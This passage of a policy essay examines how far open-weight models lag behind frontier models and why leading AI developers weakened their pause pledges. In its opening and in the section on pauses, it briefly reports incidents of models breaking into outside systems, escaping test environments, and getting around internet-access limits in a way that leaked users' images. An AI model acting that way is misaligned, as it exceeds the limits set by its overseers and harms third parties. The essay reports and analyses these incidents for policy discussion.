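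Some of the incidents of 2026 involved OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-graded developers in the industry. An unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Moonshot's K3 also escaped from a test environment. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose more than most developers, so less careful developers may have had similar incidents that nobody reported.

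Developers who lag behind could still cause a loss of control once their models reach the same level. If a single uncontrolled system were enough for a catastrophe, the most careless developer at that level would matter a great deal.

### How far behind the laggards are

In late 2026, the best open models were a few months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly released closed model had first matched the best open models' scores on a general index of ability. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out.

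Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives two estimates of the usual gap. One comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and Mozilla calculated the other from METR's data on the length of tasks AI models can complete. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a larger gap in hacking for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cybersecurity index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that result in *The Epoch Brief* in October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were public.

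| What the measure covers | Which models | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General ability (Raschka) | Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model | 177 days |
| General ability (Epoch, in Mozilla) | Open models on average | About 4 months |
| Length of tasks (METR data, in Mozilla) | Open models | About 4.4 months |
| Hacking (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

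Mozilla promotes open software, but its figures are in line with the view of a competitor, Amodei, who wrote in November that frontier American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (the passage appears in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

xAI is harder to place. Gleave thought in late 2025 that Grok was "not that far behind in absolute terms". In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's general index, as Mantell and Stewart report. Musk chose Opus 5.5 for some of Grok Bot's work that same month, which suggests that SpaceX considered Grok weaker at those jobs. Amodei's remark that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart may or may not include xAI.

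These comparisons include only public models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The public gap usually matters more for misuse by outsiders, since most attackers can't use a model before its release. But private models matter more for loss of control, because a model can escape while its developer is still testing it.

### What a few months are worth

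A short lag means a danger that starts with the leaders soon spreads to the laggards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the company's first model to meet its "Critical" threshold for hacking. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

If the best open models stay six or seven months behind on hacking, one will reach that level in March or April 2027. If the lag were three months, like Kimi's on general ability, one would reach it in December 2026.

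Astra's safeguards matter a lot until an open model can give attackers the same help, and much less afterwards. Suppose the companies that run hospital software need four months to find and fix its worst flaws. A six-month lag between Astra and the open model gives them enough time if they start at once, but a three-month lag doesn't. Defences against a new pathogen could take years, so either lag would be too short.

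Premise 5 therefore becomes truer over time for any particular danger. When a dangerous ability first appears, the leaders' practices are the urgent concern. Several months later, the ability is easier to get from the laggards, and by then the leaders have usually moved on to a new one.

The lag may shrink. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But that forecast is shaky, because the gap resets with each round of releases.

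### Why the leaders weakened their pledges

Careless developers can also make the leaders less careful. If a leader pauses to improve its safeguards and a careless competitor keeps going, the leader loses customers and influence, and the competitor builds the dangerous model anyway. The leader loses more by pausing when the competitor is close behind.

The Future of Life Institute found in its Summer 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. Some had made those pledges depend on what competitors did. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel warned that such conditions encourage a race to the bottom, since each company can point to the others.

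Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause always had an exception. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that a footnote originally let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the pledge let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

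In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment and split its policy into things it would do regardless and recommendations for the whole industry. It argued in the policy that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and added that this hadn't happened yet. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

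Anthropic (2026) blamed unclear test results, slow government action and requirements that no company could meet alone, as well as competitors. For example, it cited a RAND report that found the highest standard for protecting model weights from theft was "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause. All of these problems except competition would exist even if every laggard closed down.

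### Which competitors did they mean?

Anthropic's promises to delay, set out in an appendix to its policy, cover "highly capable" models, such as one that could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Who could release it from the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | It will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Any competitor about to build such a model, however careful |
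| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | It will delay until it matches or exceeds them | One competitor near the front without such measures |
| A competitor has a better precaution that costs no more to copy | It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay | Nobody |

OpenAI alone could release Anthropic from the first promise by staying close. Mistral probably couldn't, because its models are too weak. A careless developer near the front, perhaps xAI or Moonshot, could release Anthropic from the second promise. But so could another leader, and no leader scored above a D+ for existential safety in the summer index. Anthropic would be in much the same position if the only other developers were OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

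The clause in OpenAI's policy refers more directly to careless developers. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

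The check on overall risk makes most sense on the weakest-link view. If the least careful developer's model already helps anyone who asks with an attack, slightly loosening ChatGPT's safeguards adds little danger. But if OpenAI's model is six months ahead, it can help with attacks that the other model can't, and the other developer's carelessness is a poor reason to loosen them. The clause covers any frontier developer, so OpenAI could invoke it against Google as well as xAI.

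The institute's reviewers said little about the other two companies. One noted that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had backslid too. The reviewer didn't name a competitor that either company was worried about.

The leaders' behaviour towards one another also suggests that they are each other's main competitors. Axios reported that OpenAI announced its deal for classified networks within hours of the Pentagon dropping Claude. On the available evidence, laggards gave the leaders an argument for loosening their pledges, but competition among the leaders would probably have been enough to make them do so.

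### The leaders paused anyway

In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release, and it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. In September, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, that pause followed several safety incidents. In one, an agent got around limits on its internet access and used public chatbot services, which led to a leak of users' images.

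Anthropic then delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

If Moonshot kept moving at full speed, the six-week wait gave up to 45% of the 93-day lead that the closed models had over Kimi K3.1 Pro in December. A leader that waits loses the full six weeks if the laggards would make the same discoveries by themselves, but less if they mostly copy the leaders' methods, because waiting then slows them down too. Anthropic's warning about who would set the pace is much more convincing if the laggards don't need to copy.

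OpenAI called its September pause costly, yet it still shared first place on Epoch's index in October. Evidently, at least one leader can pause briefly without falling behind. Voluntary pauses don't replace the old pledges, though, because a company can choose a convenient time for them. A pledge matters most when a competitor is about to overtake the company that made it, which is when the new policies give the leaders more freedom to continue.

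Both companies now want rules that would bind their competitors too. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which OpenAI argues that a developer holding back alone can fall behind competitors. Under its proposal, every developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing each new threshold.

### Is it enough to move the leaders?

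A defender of the race to the top can accept that it doesn't affect the laggards and still think it worthwhile. The leaders build the most capable systems, so making those systems safer helps most with loss of control. It also delays misuse, since attackers have to wait for the laggards to catch up. In the invented table, halving Leader A's failure rate prevents almost as much damage as making Laggard C perfectly safe.

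The leaders' safety methods also spread. Since Anthropic published its safety policy, 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund, and California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks in their rules. Such laws can bind the least careful developers even if no customer has ever pressed them on safety.

But developers copy some methods much more readily than others. Gleave's example of a success is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give answers like those they preferred. No law requires it, but developers use it because their models would be worse without it. A laggard has much less reason to copy a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, since it costs money and annoys some biologists.

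Companies that copy a leading developer's precautions can also follow it when it drops one. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without adopting the new risk reports that partly make up for it.

Even if a laggard wants to copy a leader, the leader's methods may not suit its products, since filters outside the model do little for open-weight models. For these models, Gleave recommends research on safeguards that survive tampering and on removing dangerous material before training, as Moonshot did with material on hacking. A leader worried about misuse of the laggards' models could do more by publishing that research than by slightly improving its own filters.
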